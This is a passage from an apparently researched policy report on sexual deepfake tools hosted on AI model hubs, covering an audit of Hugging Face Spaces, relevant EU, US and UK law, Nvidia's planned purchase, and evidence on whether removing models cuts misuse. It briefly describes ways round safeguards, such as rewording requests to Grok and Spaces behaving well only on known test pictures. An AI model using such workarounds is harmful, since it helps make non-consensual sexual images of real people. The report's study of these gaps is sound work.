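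Hugging Face's control has gaps. A Space can send requests to an outside service, in which case Hugging Face runs the page but not the model. Anyone with a suitable computer can also copy a public Space's code and run it elsewhere. Users can duplicate the Space under another Hugging Face account too, but the duplicate still runs on the company's machines, so the company can switch it off.

### Few Spaces check what they produce

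In July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit of Spaces and the sexual images people try to make with them. Bouchaud and Semenzin first collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative AI on 25 June, up to 100 from each. They then used GLM-5.2 to search the code of those that produce images or video for any check on inputs or outputs.

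Only 3% of the Spaces reviewed checked the output, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted. In a later letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan put the number of Spaces reviewed at nearly 500, so the 3% would be about 15. Most of those used a program that comes with Stable Diffusion, which examines each finished picture and returns an error if the picture looks sexually explicit.

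The review covered only safeguards that Space creators had written into their own code, so it would miss any inside a model, at an outside service a Space relies on, or in Hugging Face's own systems. It excluded private and gated Spaces, and paying users can also hide a Space's code while keeping the app public. Bouchaud and Semenzin don't report checking GLM-5.2's readings by hand, and they accept that some may be wrong. Many of the Spaces may also be poor tools for making fake nudes, so the missing checks matter more in some than in others.

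Adding a check isn't hard. In *[Ethics] Concern about generating photorealistic human video*, a visitor to a Space that turns text into video asked its makers to screen requests. The makers had looked at some of the requests and found them "a bit too inappropriate", so they connected the Space to Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity. They admitted this wasn't a perfect solution. Perspective API was built to catch abusive comments, so it might well pass a politely worded request for nudity.

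### Seven of nine editing models complied

Missing checks would matter less if the models themselves refused such requests. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a plain six-word prompt asking for the same picture with the person topless. Seven of the top nine models complied.

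*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request. The researchers didn't try the usual ways of getting past a refusal, so the two models that didn't comply might have complied with a different prompt.

Testing nine models with one prompt is enough to show that the ability is common among popular editors, but not to give a reliable rate for all of them. The test evaluated the models themselves, although much of the press coverage described it as a test of Spaces. A Space with an output check could have blocked the picture, but so few Spaces have one that the distinction probably makes little difference.

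These were popular general image editors, which people also use to remove backgrounds and restore old photographs. A moderator who judged a Space by its name and description would find nothing wrong with many of them. Other Spaces are more open about their purpose. Bouchaud and Semenzin found undressing tools by searching for Spaces tagged as unsafe for work. They also found posts on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by price and by how well each preserved the victim's face. The company could remove such posts without inspecting any requests.

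### What visitors asked for

To find out how people use such tools, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces and spent a week recording what visitors submitted. The Spaces never produced a picture and showed every visitor a generic error message. The researchers kept the requests but no account names, internet addresses or other identifying data, and a notice told visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to.

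After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. They used Google's Gemma 4 model to classify the requests and checked a subset by hand, but they don't report how often the model was right. The numbers in the last column are approximations calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of request | Published share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | – | 1,081 |
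| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualizing a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where the person is a woman | 95% of the 655 | 622 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

The figure for minors is slightly uncertain. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a follow-up note by Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), puts it at up to 4.5% of all requests, or about 49. On either figure, a handful of unadvertised Spaces received around seven requests a day involving minors.

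Recognizable people appeared in only 3.6% of requests, so blocking a list of famous names or faces would stop very little of this misuse. The low share fits the evidence from 4chan, where more than half of the sexual images and videos depicted people who weren't celebrities.

The experiment can't show how many of the people depicted were real or how many had consented. Some of the pictures may have come from an AI model, and some visitors may have uploaded pictures of themselves or of a consenting partner. The experiment also can't show how many people made the requests. The researchers didn't log accounts, so if someone kept getting an error and reworded a request for a nude image ten times, those ten versions could count as ten requests.

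Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound for the explicit content that such Spaces handle, because they hadn't advertised theirs as sexual. A Space advertised as an undressing tool would surely receive a higher share. But the figure could be too high for ordinary image editors, because people who want to remove a background can use Gemini or ChatGPT. People whose requests those services refuse have to look elsewhere, and they may be the most willing to try an unknown Space. The figure doesn't apply to the many Spaces that transcribe speech or translate text.

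Even so, several hundred attempts in a week are strong evidence of demand. They also show that whoever writes a Space can record everything visitors submit, including photographs.

### Is filtering technically impossible?

The main source for Hugging Face's reply to the audit is Hassan's letter, which draws on reporting by WIRED magazine. The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how widely developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform wasn't technically possible.

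That statement is defensible if "across the platform" means every Space. According to Hugging Face's *Spaces*, authors can use Docker, a system for packaging software, instead of Gradio to "host an arbitrary Dockerfile", so they can run almost any program. No single filter could read every prompt, because one program may receive it as plain text while another may scramble it in the browser or send it straight to an outside server. Google and OpenAI can filter prompts more easily because they control the model, the program around it and the page where people type.

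Civitai offers a closer comparison. Strangers make the models there too, but people who run them on the site use Civitai's own generator, so one filter can cover many models. When 404 Media tested an early version of the filter for *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, it blocked sexual requests naming some celebrities but allowed requests naming others. Stan mentions that people also got around the limits on Grok, the hosted chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, by asking for a transparent bikini. A company that controls the generator can therefore filter requests, though it will miss some.

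Hugging Face has less control than Civitai over the average Space, but more over the popular image editors. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83% of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces (about 46) used Gradio. Gradio apps usually accept requests from other programs in a standard form, so software can test them without anyone clicking through each page.

AI Forensics built a prototype to do this in August. It gives a Space a picture of a person and a request to undress them. One program compares the face in the result with the original, and another checks for nudity. If the face still matches and the body is undressed, the Space can make fake nudes of anyone whose picture a visitor uploads. The face comparison matters because a nude picture of an invented person isn't NCII.

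The prototype found "multiple" Spaces with this ability, but Bouchaud and Faddoul don't give a total or an error rate. They acknowledge that the cutoff for a matching face is arbitrary and that some Spaces can't be queried automatically. A nudity detector would also miss degrading pictures in which the woman stays dressed. The test wouldn't catch a Space that makes a celebrity's face from a name alone, because there is no uploaded picture to compare.

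A Space could change after passing the test, but Hugging Face rebuilds a Space whenever its code changes and could repeat the test then. An author might also program a Space to behave well when it receives a known test picture, so Hugging Face would need to vary the pictures.

Hugging Face would still have to decide what to do with a Space that failed. Seven of the nine leading editing models would probably fail, and deleting every Space that uses them would take useful tools away from many honest people. Requiring an output check would make more sense. The programs that compare faces and detect nudity could examine each finished picture before the visitor saw it. This would add some cost and delay, and it would block adults who wanted nude pictures of themselves, because the software can't determine whether the person in a photograph has consented.

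ZeroGPU gives Hugging Face a practical way to impose such a rule. The service works only with Gradio, and every Space that uses it must include Hugging Face software that requests the processor each time. The company's documentation describes no content check at that point, but the company could make one a condition of free processing. A determined developer could evade the check by disguising the picture until it had passed. Most developers of popular editors probably wouldn't bother, since they seem to have left out safeguards more from lack of interest than from a wish to help abusers.

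Banned authors would also face some delay in coming back. An account can host ZeroGPU Spaces for free only if it has a verified email address and is more than 30 days old, and it can host at most two. Someone could create spare accounts in advance or pay for a subscription, but both take more effort than re-uploading a deleted LoRA under a new name.

The company's statement is therefore right about a filter for every possible Space, but it doesn't explain why the most popular image editors lack checks. Hugging Face ranks those Spaces, shows them to visitors and in many cases pays for the computing.

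### Senator Hassan's questions

Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on 30 July 2026, two days after the audit came out. She asked how the company had reviewed image-editing Spaces before they went public, how it responded to prompts that broke its rules, and whether it had extra safeguards against sexual images of children or of people who hadn't consented.

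On the claim about technical limits, she asked whether the company had ever tried to filter prompts or scan outputs, and what exactly had prevented it. She also asked how responsibility is divided among Hugging Face, the author of a Space, the model's developer and any outside service. Another question was how a person could report that someone had used a Space to make sexual images of them. A form on each Space's page wouldn't help much, because a victim may have only the picture and no way to tell which Space produced it.

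The letter requested answers by 20 August but couldn't compel a reply. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published one by December 2026, although it may have answered the committee privately. It also hasn't announced any general filter for Spaces. AI Forensics was still finding Spaces that could undress people in August, after it had given the company advance notice of its findings and published its report.

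France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the audit's findings to the European Commission, to the media regulator Arcom and to Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal online content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

Hassan also asked how many Spaces the company had identified as capable of making such images, and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. Hugging Face could use its own records to count the Spaces it removed, but it would probably need a test like AI Forensics' to count those that remain.

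## What do law and ownership require of hubs?

Hugging Face was free to ignore Senator Hassan's letter, but laws are harder to ignore. By December 2026 the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all had laws against sexual deepfakes. Most of these laws apply to the person who makes or shares an image, or to the website that shows it. Whether they also cover a hub that only stores the model often depends on definitions written for other kinds of business.

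### Europe's rules for hosts

Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has applied to nearly every company that stores files for its users. It defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. A file of weights is information, so the act's rules on illegal content can apply to a hub that stores one, but only if another law makes the file or its distribution illegal.

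Courts disagree about when weights are illegal in themselves. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion wasn't an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model didn't store them. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorised. Both cases were about copyright, but the same question would arise if a model had memorised someone's private data.

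Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for an illegal file it doesn't know about. It can lose that protection if it receives a notice that makes the illegality obvious and doesn't act quickly. The act also rules out any general duty to monitor what users upload. Hugging Face's practice of waiting for reports therefore broadly meets European law's requirements for hosts.

Suppose a woman in France reports a LoRA of her face whose page on Hugging Face shows sexual sample images. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the company has to confirm that it received her notice, decide on it, and tell her the result and how to challenge it. If the company removes the model, it must give the uploader its reasons. The uploader then has at least six months to complain, and the company can't decide the complaint by software alone. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues,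 2026) points out that the act sets no fixed deadline for removal.

Some of Hugging Face's known practices fit these duties poorly. Its report button opens a public discussion, which isn't an obvious way to confirm receipt of a complaint or announce a decision. The duty to give reasons also covers demotion, so the company has to tell uploaders when it hides a rule-breaking model from the trending list. Gorwa and Veale found that it didn't routinely disclose this.

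All but the smallest hosts must also publish a report at least once a year stating how many notices they received, what they did about them, how long it took and how many people complained. Such a report would fill most of the gaps in what the public knows about moderation on Hugging Face. The company's log of takedown requests covers too little to meet the requirement, and it is unclear whether the company publishes a separate report that does.

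The act's strongest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and manage systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, according to the EU data protection board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). Hugging Face doesn't appear to be on the list of such platforms. With 18 million users worldwide, it is unlikely to qualify, although the act also counts visitors without accounts.

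Shultz and colleagues consider this threshold a serious weakness because most of the harm they study occurs on small sites, often offshore. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Pages about another 22 members put an undressing tool beside their biography or portrait.

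### The ban on undressing tools

An EU ban on AI systems that make NCII or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban amends the AI Act and forbids "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such a system (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

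A provider, meaning whoever develops a system and releases it under their own name, is covered by the ban in two situations. The first is when the system is intended to make this material. The second is when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

The second situation closely resembles what AI Forensics found in its audit of Spaces. The author of an image editor that undresses people on request may now be breaking the law, even if its page advertises only background removal. The law also applies to authors who live outside the EU if they supply the system there. An open-source license doesn't protect them, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned ones.

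The ban's effect on hubs is less clear. In May, Euronews (2026) reported that the provisional deal would affect organizations that "use or host" such software, but the wording Jarovsky quotes doesn't mention hosting. The table gives the most likely reading under the AI Act's definitions, which no court has yet applied to a model hub.

| Conduct | Does the ban apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a Space made to undress people | Yes, if the author supplies it as part of a commercial activity | A free service can still be commercial |
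| Publishing a general image editor that undresses people on request | Probably, on the same condition | The result is foreseeable and nothing prevents it |
| Hosting somebody else's Space | Probably not directly | The author is normally the provider |
| Uploading a LoRA of a real woman's face | Unclear | A model becomes a "system" only with other parts, such as a user interface, and a hobbyist may not be acting commercially |
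| Hosting that LoRA | Probably not | The hub didn't develop it or release it under its own name |
| Making fake nudes at home | No | The AI Act excludes purely personal use, which is left to national criminal law |

Hugging Face may still have to act under the two European laws combined. If the AI Act makes it illegal to supply a particular Space, that Space is probably illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Once Hugging Face receives a clear notice, it would have to remove the Space or risk liability. A complaint with a picture of the Space's output might be enough. The argument is much weaker for a LoRA with an innocent description, because its illegality is far from obvious.

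Stan reported in July on the argument that the ban would miss the point because tools that undress people don't need to be apps. That now looks too pessimistic about Spaces, which have a web page and a button, like an app. The criticism is fair for weights that people download and run themselves.

Before lawmakers agreed on the text, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, worried that a ban might go too far for open-source AI. It wanted the rule to cover only systems whose makers neither add adequate safeguards nor respond to misuse. The final law is fairly close to that. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explain its purpose, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how a developer released the system, for example as open source. A developer presumably doesn't have to recall copies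 it can't reach. Providers that keep control through a platform or web interface are expected to do more, which could include offering ways to track and report misuse. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models too, and would require hosts and payment companies to check whom they serve.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain or go to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for most companies but the lower one for small and medium-sized companies, according to Jarovsky. A firm with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined no more than €70,000.

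On the first day, the European Commission used its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps. It explained that app stores are often the main way people reach these apps. It named no model hub, even though France's high commissioner for children had referred the audit of Hugging Face to it. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so it can still clarify how the ban treats LoRAs and hubs.

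The ban covers images, video, audio and similar material, so it gives Hugging Face no reason to remove a language model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

### American law covers the picture

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Since May 2026, sites that mainly carry users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Civitai, which hosts picture galleries, is almost certainly covered, and Hugging Face probably is too.

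A request under the act has to identify an image. If the woman in the earlier example lived in Ohio, she could have the sample pictures removed within two days, but the act wouldn't require Hugging Face to delete the LoRA that made them. The uploader could also take down the pictures himself and leave the model up.

Section 230, a 1996 law, also protects American hubs. It shields websites from most civil claims over what their users post, and it probably covers model files that users upload. The case for protection is weaker for a Space (an app hosted on Hugging Face) that generates pictures, because Hugging Face's own computers help produce them. No court appears to have decided either question for a model hub.

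A California law, AB 621, comes closer to covering hubs. Since January 2026 it has allowed claims against companies that knowingly help someone run a service whose main purpose is making sexual deepfakes. A company is presumed to have acted knowingly if it keeps supplying such a service for more than 30 days after receiving evidence about it. That presumption could apply to Hugging Face if it kept providing computing power to a Space built to undress people in images. The law would be hard to apply to a general image editor, which has many other uses, or to a stored file, which isn't a service.

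The main state laws on advanced AI, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, put duties on the large developers that train models, not on sites that distribute other people's models. Lawsuits have also targeted others, as when San Francisco sued the people who ran undressing websites rather than the hubs that carried the models those sites used. No public American case appears to have held a hub responsible for what a user did with a downloaded model.

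### Britain's new offenses

British law has gone further than American law in making nudification tools themselves illegal. In October 2026 the interior ministry published police guidance on new offenses of making or supplying these tools, which it calls "purported intimate image generators" (Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026)). Its publication suggests the offenses are in force or soon will be, but the announcement gives no start date.

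The word "supplying" is hard to apply to hubs. An uploader who publishes an undressing tool seems to be supplying it. A hub that doesn't know what the tool does has a good argument that it isn't supplying the tool, but that argument weakens once the hub receives a specific warning.

In 2025, the government proposed a separate offense for AI tools made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offense would cover possessing such a tool as well as making or supplying it, so police could act against someone who has an open-weight model of this kind at home, even after every hub has deleted it. It is unclear when the offense takes effect.

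The laws below cover intimate images and do not apply to a hub that stores a model. Under a 2025 law for England and Wales, it is a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask someone else to. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, notes that only magistrates' courts can try these cases. She also finds that a number of countries punish distributing sexual deepfakes, and a smaller but growing number punish making them. In South Korea, even watching them is punishable by up to three years in prison.

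The Online Safety Act affects hubs more directly. It requires services that carry users' content to assess the risk of illegal material and remove any they learn about. Its definition of content includes "data of any description", which seems to cover model weights. If supplying an undressing model is a crime, a hub may therefore have to treat the file as illegal content, much as in the EU. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

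On 24 July 2025, Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom and gave the Online Safety Act as the reason. Strict rules on age checks for pornography took effect the next day, and Civitai hosted a great deal of pornography. We can therefore infer little from the block about whether the act would have required Civitai to remove any particular model. British users could still reach the site through a VPN and keep any models they had already downloaded.

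### What companies have promised

Some companies have also made promises that no law requires. In April 2024 the child-safety nonprofit Thorn and another nonprofit, All Tech Is Human, published a set of principles called Safety by Design. Civitai, which reports its enforcement figures to Thorn, signed them, as did Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI.

The signatories promised to keep child abuse material out of their training data and to test whether their models could produce it. Under two commitments that apply directly to hubs, companies should assess models before hosting them and remove tools built to sexualise children. A hub that did both would do more than the Digital Services Act requires, since the act lets it wait for a notice before acting.

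Signatories also agreed to report on their progress, but Thorn mostly has to rely on what they tell it. It can't inspect a company's systems or fine one that falls behind, though it can publish what a company hasn't done, as it did with Civitai in 2024. The principles cover only children, so a hub can keep every promise in them and still host LoRAs for making fake nudes of adult women.

### What Nvidia would be buying

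Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. As of 4 December, the deal still needed regulatory clearance, and the companies aimed to close it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive told reporters that the deal was still going ahead despite recent changes in Nvidia's leadership.

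Nvidia has published no moderation plan. In the announcement, Huang mentions safety once, listing it with reliability and model evaluation as things Nvidia's engineers could help improve. He is much more specific about openness, promising that the site will keep supporting models from every developer and won't require anyone to use Nvidia's chips.

Money would make some kinds of moderation easier. Spending five minutes on each of the roughly 6,500 new repositories a day would take about 540 hours daily, or roughly 95 full-time employees. Hiring that many people would be a large commitment for Hugging Face but a trivial one for Nvidia. The reviewers would catch explicit file names and sexual sample images, but not a LoRA renamed "Test model".

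Nvidia would also have more to lose in court. The AI Act's maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole "undertaking", which under EU law usually includes both a parent company and a subsidiary it controls. Nvidia's revenue was over $200 billion in its last financial year, so the 7% maximum would be more than $14 billion, which is more than it is paying for Hugging Face. A fine close to that is very unlikely, especially as hosting alone probably doesn't break the ban. But with so much at stake, Nvidia may prefer to remove doubtful Spaces before a regulator or court considers whether hosting them is legal. Private litigants are also more likely to sue a wealthy owner.

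On the other hand, Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the site large and permissive. *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Nvidia is betting on open-source AI to drive its growth, and people who run open models need chips. Face LoRAs hardly matter to that business, so deleting them would cost Nvidia almost nothing. Deleting large language models would be harder to justify commercially, because a company that wants to run GLM-5.3 or one of its derivatives needs data-center hardware, the kind of product Nvidia most wants to sell.

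Card companies were able to force Civitai to change its rules because it depended on them to process payments. They would have little leverage over Nvidia, but its shareholders and government customers could pressure it.

The deal would also give Nvidia ownership of the main hub, Hugging Face, where it is the largest contributor of open models, with more than 500 released. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals.

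These competition questions could also affect moderation. If Hugging Face removed GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, Z.ai could complain that Nvidia was getting rid of a competitor to its own Nemotron models. Published criteria, or tests by an outside body such as CAISI, would make the removal easier to defend. Without them, the new owner might find it safer to leave a rival's dangerous model up than to justify removing it.

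## Does making models harder to get reduce misuse?

With Nvidia's money, Hugging Face could remove far more models than it does now. People disagree about whether that would reduce misuse, because someone who can't get a model from one site can often get it from another. Both sides accept that a determined person will still get the model, but they disagree about whether removing it would stop less determined people.

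### Two arguments

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, call the case against removal the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. Copying a published model costs almost nothing, so at least one copy will survive any removal.
2. Anyone who wants to misuse the model will find that copy, or another tool that does the same job.
3. Misuse therefore continues as before, and removal achieves nothing.

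Kamachee and colleagues reject this argument. Their own case rests on friction, the extra time, money or skill that a rule adds:

1. Most people who would misuse a model are casual, with little skill or patience.
2. Removing the model from the obvious places makes it harder to get.
3. Some casual people then give up, and don't do something equally harmful instead.
4. Total harm therefore falls, even if every determined person gets through.

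The argument that it is too late to restrict a model after release is usually right that copies of popular models survive. It is much less convincing when it assumes that everyone who wants a copy will find one. Kamachee and colleagues point out that many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are minors, and a 14-year-old who has to install three programs may well lose interest. But the case for making models harder to get also depends on what share of would-be abusers are casual, which nobody seems to have measured.

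### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people look for a model to make fake nudes, and the hub has just deleted it. Every determined person finds another source. Some of the casual ones do too, depending on how easy it is to find. With invented numbers, this is how many of the 1,000 still end up with a working tool:

| | 90% of casual people find the next source | 20% of casual people find it |
|---|---|---|
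| 800 casual, 200 determined | 920 | 360 |
| 200 casual, 800 determined | 980 | 840 |

The same deletion stops 64% of people in one case and 2% in another. The share who give up is the share who are casual multiplied by the share of those who don't find the next source, so deletion does little if either share is small.

Counting people can also exaggerate the benefit. Suppose a casual person would have made two images and a determined one 50. In the best case in the table, the number of people falls by 64%, but the number of images falls by only 11%, from 11,600 to 10,320. The number of images is an imperfect measure of harm too, because a boy who sends two fake nudes of a classmate around their school may do more damage than a man who keeps 50 pictures of an actress to himself. In hacking, one skilled group could cause most of the damage, so stopping hundreds of amateurs might hardly matter.

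Someone who can't find a deleted model can use a different tool instead of looking for another copy. A man looking for a LoRA of a colleague might use a Space that generates a nude image of her from one photograph, which is easier than using a LoRA. If a hub deletes the LoRAs but leaves such Spaces up, casual users will have little trouble finding a substitute.

### After a new law and a shutdown

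*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) provides the best evidence on outcomes. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which the president had already indicated he would sign. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as a single shock and looked for its effects on three other forums.

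One was the adult-requests board on 4chan. The other two were large forums for sexual images, which they call Websites A and B to avoid sending them visitors. The data cover weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025. For A and B, the data also include new contributors, meaning people who hadn't posted in the previous two months.

A forum's traffic rises and falls for many reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro instead used synthetic control. For each section with deepfakes, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section before the shock. For example, if a mixture of 70% of one section and 30% of another had matched the deepfake section for months, the same mixture after April would give an estimate of what would have happened there without the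 shock. The effect is the difference between that estimate and the real count.

They checked each result by pretending the shock had hit each of the other sections instead. If several of those sections also drifted far from their own mixtures, the gap in the deepfake section could easily be due to chance.

| Section and measure | Average weekly difference from the estimate | Rank among all sections tested |
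|---|---|---|
| 4chan adult requests, posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A deepfakes, posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A deepfakes, new contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B "AI-generated", posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B "AI-generated", new contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B "Fakes", posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B "Celebrities", posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

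The ranking accounts for how well each mixture fitted before the shock. A section would rank first out of ten by chance one time in ten, so the 4chan result is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The results in the last two rows could easily be due to chance, and users on Website B may just have changed how they tagged their posts. But none of the forums shows the clear, lasting fall in deepfake activity that one would expect if the law and the shutdown had deterred people.

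Most of the extra posts on 4chan came from people who wanted images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts and found that 86.1% asked for a sexual fake. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, often described as girlfriends, coworkers or classmates.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity to other sites. This had happened before, when MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018. But people leaving MrDeepfakes probably can't account for most of the increase. The site had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that number. The two sites may count posts differently, but the gap is very large.

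Better tools are another likely explanation. AI image and video models improved quickly in 2025, which would have increased deepfake posts much more than posts of ordinary pornography, so comparing the two can't fully separate the effect of better tools from the effect of the law. The timing is also unclear, because activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, before either event and around a British deadline under the Online Safety Act. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April after an incident, which complicates its comparison too.

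The study is also only an indirect test of removing models. It counts posts, not downloads, and it misses people who gave up or made images privately. The forums kept growing after Civitai banned models of real people, less than a month after the House vote, but the data can't separate the ban's effect from everything else. There was also little enforcement to test. The act's removal rule hadn't taken effect yet, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign of takedowns on any of the three sites. Website A appears to ignore removal requests. The results are strong evidence that closing one site and announcing a law aren't enough, but they don't show what would happen if all the large hubs removed the tools.

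### What piracy can teach

Kamachee and colleagues' main evidence that friction works comes from online piracy. They cite a finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. In the Hudson Institute memo they use as their source, Michael Smith, a professor who studies digital media, puts the rise at "more than 14 percent" for e-books. The search engines had removed only some of the links, so anyone willing to keep looking could still find a free copy.

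Other piracy research shows that making something harder to get can fail when people have easy alternatives. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* examined court orders that made British internet providers block piracy sites. Blocking only The Pirate Bay in 2012 did little to increase the use of legal services, because its users switched to mirrors and other piracy sites or used a VPN. When providers blocked 19 major sites in late 2013, people who had used those sites increased their visits to paid streaming services by 12% on average.

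The heaviest users of the 19 sites increased their visits to paid services by 23.6%, and the lightest by 3.5%. Heavy users had lost more, which supports the view that the blocks caused the change. The difference also suggests that frequent misusers aren't necessarily determined, and many may do it because it's easy.

Closing a single site can work if the site is dominant enough. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, another study Smith worked on, found that closing Megaupload, then the largest site of its type, raised three film studios' digital revenues by 6.5% to 8.5%.

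Piracy is a useful but imperfect comparison for deepfakes. A person who can't pirate a film can pay for it, but a man who wants fake nudes of a particular woman has no lawful version to switch to. He might settle for ordinary pornography or give up, but he has more reason to keep looking. The piracy studies also measured legal sales or visits, so a 14% rise in e-book sales doesn't mean that piracy fell by 14%, and there is no equivalent figure for deepfakes.

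Film pirates also have to find a new file for every film, while someone who has downloaded a general undressing model never has to go back to the hub. A LoRA that depicts one person is more like a pirated film, because each new target requires another file. Removing these LoRAs could therefore discourage repeat users more than removing general models would, except where newer tools need only a photograph.

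A small extra obstacle might deter more people from running an image model at home than from streaming a pirated film, because running the model already takes a suitable computer and some patience, while streaming takes a couple of clicks. This difference disappears when the tool runs in a browser.

If the comparison with piracy sites holds at all, hubs will achieve more by acting together. Civitai's ban on models of real people was closer to blocking The Pirate Bay alone than to blocking 19 sites at once, because at the time Tensor.Art was still accepting such models and volunteers were copying thousands of them to Hugging Face.

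### Safeguards that travel with the model

A hub's rules stop applying to a model once it leaves the hub. If a model never learned a particular skill, however, every copy starts without it, including copies on mirror sites. The British government's AI Security Institute has warned that increasingly capable open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This risk is a good reason to act before release.

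Developers can remove harmful material from the training data, or train a finished model to forget it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that people can reverse the second method by training the model further on fewer than 100 examples. They find that filtering the training data holds up better, although developers can't be sure of finding all the harmful material in such large datasets.

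The best-known comparison is between two versions of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the first on a collection that included a lot of pornography, but filtered out adult images for version 2, released three months later in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for both versions using the words "nsfw", "nude" and "naked", and also counted the models built on each. The last row below is their counts of sexual models divided by the ratios they published.

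| On Civitai | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 1 divided by version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image results for the three words | At least 179,345 | 128 | 1,401 |
| Sexual models | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| Other models | About 75,700 | About 930 | About 81 |

Version 2 was unpopular for every purpose, including sexual images. If its users had made sexual models as often as version 1's users did, there would have been about 456. There were 186, or 59% fewer. That difference is substantial, but much smaller than the 1,401-fold gap in image results.

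The 59% may be too low, though, because the filter could have made version 2 unpopular. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual content. Others complained that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, so the filter probably wasn't the only reason. The true effect is somewhere between the two figures.

The filter also did not affect version 1, which people could keep using. Version 2 therefore shows that filtering can make a model less useful for making sexual images, but not that it reduced the number of such images. To reduce that number, developers would have to filter most of the good new models, so that anyone who wanted an unfiltered model had to use an old one.

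The video model Wan is a counterexample. Its developer, Alibaba, reported filtering all the training data for sexual content. Yet Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open video models and found that Wan accounted for 94% of their sexual videos on Civitai. Wan also accounted for 91% of the other videos, so its general popularity explains most of the first figure. On Reddit, however, Wan's share of results in sexual forums was 2.5 times its share in ordinary ones. Alibaba hasn't explained how strictly it filtered and didn't answer the researchers' questions.

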